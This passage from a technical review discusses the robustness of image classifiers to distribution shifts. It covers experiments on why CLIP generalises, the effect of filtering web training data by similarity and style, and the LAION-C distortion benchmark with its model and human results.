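Mintun and colleagues found that training transfers between similar transformations, which suggests an explanation. Artificial blur looks like real blur, and augmentations that disturb texture have something in common with paintings, but nothing in AugMix resembles French architecture. Mintun and colleagues did not test natural shifts, so this explanation is plausible but still needs direct measurements of similarity.

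Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, provide some support for it. They sorted 40 synthetic corruptions into six groups using the overlapping score described earlier, which measures how much training on one corruption helps with another. They also measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group but only 0.10 for two in different groups, so a network's robustness to blur, for example, is a poor predictor of its robustness to colour changes.

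Test sets that covered more of the groups also predicted robustness to natural shifts better. The average correlation with ObjectNet was 0.70 for six corruptions from two groups and 0.76 for one corruption from each of the six groups. These figures are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, but they use the plain drop in accuracy. The 21 networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, so part of the correlation may reflect that better classifiers lose less accuracy on most tests.

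### What makes CLIP more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, had far higher effective robustness than earlier models. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its contrastive loss uses an image's own caption as the positive and the captions of other images as negatives. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar phrase. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels.

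So CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its data, its loss and its use of language. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which of these matters. They considered five possible causes:

1. **Size of the training set.** Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
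2. **Language during training.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one set of models on the captions with CLIP's loss and another on the class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend under natural shifts, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.
3. **Wording of the phrases at test time.** In over a hundred experiments, changing the wording affected accuracy but brought no real gain in robustness.
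4. **The contrastive loss.** Image-only contrastive networks trained on ImageNet, including SimCLR and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness.
5. **The kind of images in the training set.** Models trained on 15 million varied Flickr images were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

To test the fifth cause, they also trained a network on the Flickr images without a language model. They first trained it with SimCLR on the images alone, then trained a classifier on the 11% of images whose text matched exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

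Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images account for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Their evidence that language supervision isn't the cause is strong, but their evidence about the contrastive loss is less complete. SimCLR is also contrastive, so the Flickr experiment compares two contrastive methods. They trained an ordinary classifier from scratch on the labelled Flickr images, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison. The experiments therefore show that a contrastive loss is not enough to make a model robust, but not whether it helps when the training images are varied. All the tests used natural shifts, so they don't show what causes CLIP's robustness to noise or fog.

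### Removing images that resemble the test

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, the reason might be that the web images it was trained on include the test images or close copies of them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

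LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet categories. The ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with the least similar matches.

To measure the effect of these matches, they removed every web image that resembled a test image more than anything in ImageNet did. Let s be the cosine similarity between two images in the representation of a trained CLIP model. For test image tᵢ, the closest ImageNet training image has similarity

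$$s_i = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x),$$

and they deleted every web image whose similarity to tᵢ was above sᵢ. If the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, all web images above 0.6 went. This left a training set that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. Like the minimal sample distance, the method looks only at the nearest example.

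The baseline CLIP model, trained on ImageNet plus 200 million web images, scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the 8.3 million training images that closely matched the test drawings lowered this to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%, so the close matches explain only about a seventh of CLIP's advantage over such a model.

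### Removing a whole style

That experiment removed the web images closest to each test image but left millions of other drawings in the training set. If the test contained a drawing of a dog, for example, drawings of cats and chairs remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed drawings from the training set whatever they depicted.

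They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches and paintings, have flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, then used the classifiers to sort the 200 million images, keeping only those the classifiers could sort with about 98% precision. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 experiment's training set, which excluded close matches to six test sets, was still at least 6.4% renditions.

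They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the mix. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
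| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on random web images. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

The 17.8% accuracy is still far above guessing, so CLIP generalised somewhat from photographs to drawings. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the filtering was imperfect, and some of the remaining accuracy on renditions could come from non-natural images left in the training set. If these made up 2% of the 57 million images, there would be over a million of them.

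Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but not close copies of them. This resembles the earlier cases where networks learned a transformation from some classes and applied it to others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for other kinds of images, but they filtered by style and did not repeat the experiment for noise, blur or fog.

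### Six distortions meant to be new

Filtering the training data in this way requires training a new model each time. The alternative for existing models is to test them on distortions that are rare even on the web. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this purpose, with six distortions at five levels each.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
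| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes small pieces of other photographs on top | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |

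The shapes and stickers distortions hide more than 60% of the object at the mildest level and more than 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess.

The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Like Geirhos and colleagues, Li and colleagues used 16 broad categories, which they made from 285 ImageNet classes. Each category has 273 photographs, and the full set has 131,040 distorted images.

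### How unfamiliar is LAION-C?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, they searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer unseen, but weaker evidence that LAION-C is less familiar, since photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online. A publicly available program even inspired the code for LAION-C's glitch distortion.

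The second argument is that models find LAION-C harder. When Li and colleagues reduced ImageNet-C to the same 16 categories, accuracy levelled off near the maximum, while scores on LAION-C varied widely. But lost information could also explain the difficulty, since some LAION-C distortions cover 90% of the object.

The third argument uses the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares two sets of images by the averages and spread of their features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, then

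$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Using features from a CLIP model, Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

So LAION-C is further from a typical web image. But a distance between averages hardly reflects rare training examples, a weakness that Mintun and colleagues identified. If one web image in a million were a mosaic, the average features would hardly change, yet a collection of two billion images would contain 2,000 mosaics. A better check would be to search for the web image nearest to each distorted picture, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for drawings.

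Together, the three arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on web images, but they can't show that its distortions are entirely absent from the training data.

### Scores of models and people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models that handle both images and text (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each, for a total of 11,400 trials across all participants. Participants earned a bonus for doing well, and they practised on other distortions so that they could not learn the ones in the test.

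The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

| | All six | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H (CLIP, LAION) | 57.3 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| BEiT v2-L | 47.7 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
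| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet did far worse, although it scores 81.2% on clean photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

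Models' scores depend on more than web-scale data. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, while one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%. The two models also divide images into patches of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with covered objects. If so, stickers were somewhat familiar to it. BEiT v2 learned in a similar way and also did well on stickers, but it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, where guessing would score 6.25%, so this training evidently does not make a model robust to every kind of covering.

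Models that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do well on LAION-C. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.66 across 40 models. Ignoring ties, the two tests therefore put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Some of that agreement probably reflects general accuracy, which Taori and colleagues had corrected for but Li and colleagues did not.

### Training on the six distortions

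To find out how much information the distorted images retain, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H in the table on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with all six distortions. The model had already learned from two billion LAION images with CLIP's contrastive loss, and then from ImageNet labels.

| Distortion | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 42.4 |
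| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 42.8 |
| Average | 57.2 | 87.7 | 30.4 |

The fine-tuned network's accuracy estimates the highest accuracy a specialist could reach. Measured against that estimate, the generalisation gap averaged about 30 points, and pretraining on two billion web images had not closed it. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

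Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound for ordinary models, but the true limit may be higher. They trained one network on all six distortions rather than a separate network for each, and they note that more careful fine-tuning might improve the results. On the luminance checkerboard, another CLIP model scored 98.6% without training on the distortions, slightly above the fine-tuned network's 97.8%. EVA-G's average is about 20 points below the fine-tuned network's, with a gap of under one point on the checkerboard and 40 points on vertical lines.

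The gap grows with severity, as the table of results by level shows. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The table leaves out shapes and stickers because their published figures by level don't agree with the averages.

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0 / 96.3 | 35.8 / 88.7 | 14.7 / 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 / 95.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 | 19.4 / 90.0 |
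| Glitched | 95.9 / 98.6 | 63.6 / 95.4 | 47.1 / 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7 / 99.6 | 95.1 / 98.8 | 56.6 / 92.5 |

At the mildest level, the original model was within eight points of the fine-tuned one on three of the four distortions. At the strongest level, it trailed by 33 to 71 points. A test with only mild distortions would have made the original model look almost fully robust.

As in the section on severity, we can split the drop in accuracy into lost information and failed generalisation. On vertical lines, the original model's accuracy fell by 60.5 points between levels 1 and 5, while the fine-tuned model's fell by 5.9. The 54.6-point difference is a generalisation gap that widens with severity. On mosaics, the original model's accuracy fell by 74.3 points and the fine-tuned model's by 48.6, so about two thirds of the original model's decline probably comes from lost information.

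### Matching people without reaching the ceiling

In 2018, people did better than every network that had not trained on the distortion being tested. On LAION-C, the best models match or beat the best people on most distortions, even though people are no longer limited to seeing each image for a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift.

The best models are far ahead of people on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On glitched images and vertical lines, the best model and the best person score within three points of each other, and on mosaics the best person leads by about four. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people beat every model.

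Comparing the best person with the best model is somewhat uneven, because each person saw only two of the six distortions. That left about six people per distortion, compared with 58 vision models. The average person scored 47.0%, about 20 points below EVA-G and 41 below the fine-tuned network.

These results are compatible with a 30-point generalisation gap because people also miss information that a fine-tuned network can learn to extract. Human accuracy measures how well one visual system copes with an unfamiliar distortion, so a model can exceed it and still miss much of the information in the image.

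Models and people also appear to use different information. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*, which asks whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance would predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a model is right on 60% of images and a person on 50%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. If they agree on 65%, κ is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. Between models and people, κ ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

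One likely difference is the use of the background. At the higher levels, stickers hide nearly all of the object, yet some models still name it correctly, probably from visible bits of water, grass or sky. The fine-tuned network may use such clues even more. Correct answers reached this way count towards test accuracy, but the strategy would fail if the object appeared in an unusual place.

The network in the fine-tuning experiment trained on all six distortions, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new one. Training on five and testing on the sixth would, though some held-out distortions would be easier than others. Shapes cover the object much as stickers do, and mosaics, like stickers, contain pieces of other photographs, so a network tested on stickers would already have trained on two similar distortions. Vertical lines would be a better test because none of the other five is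 obviously similar, and fine-tuning showed that they leave most of the information intact.
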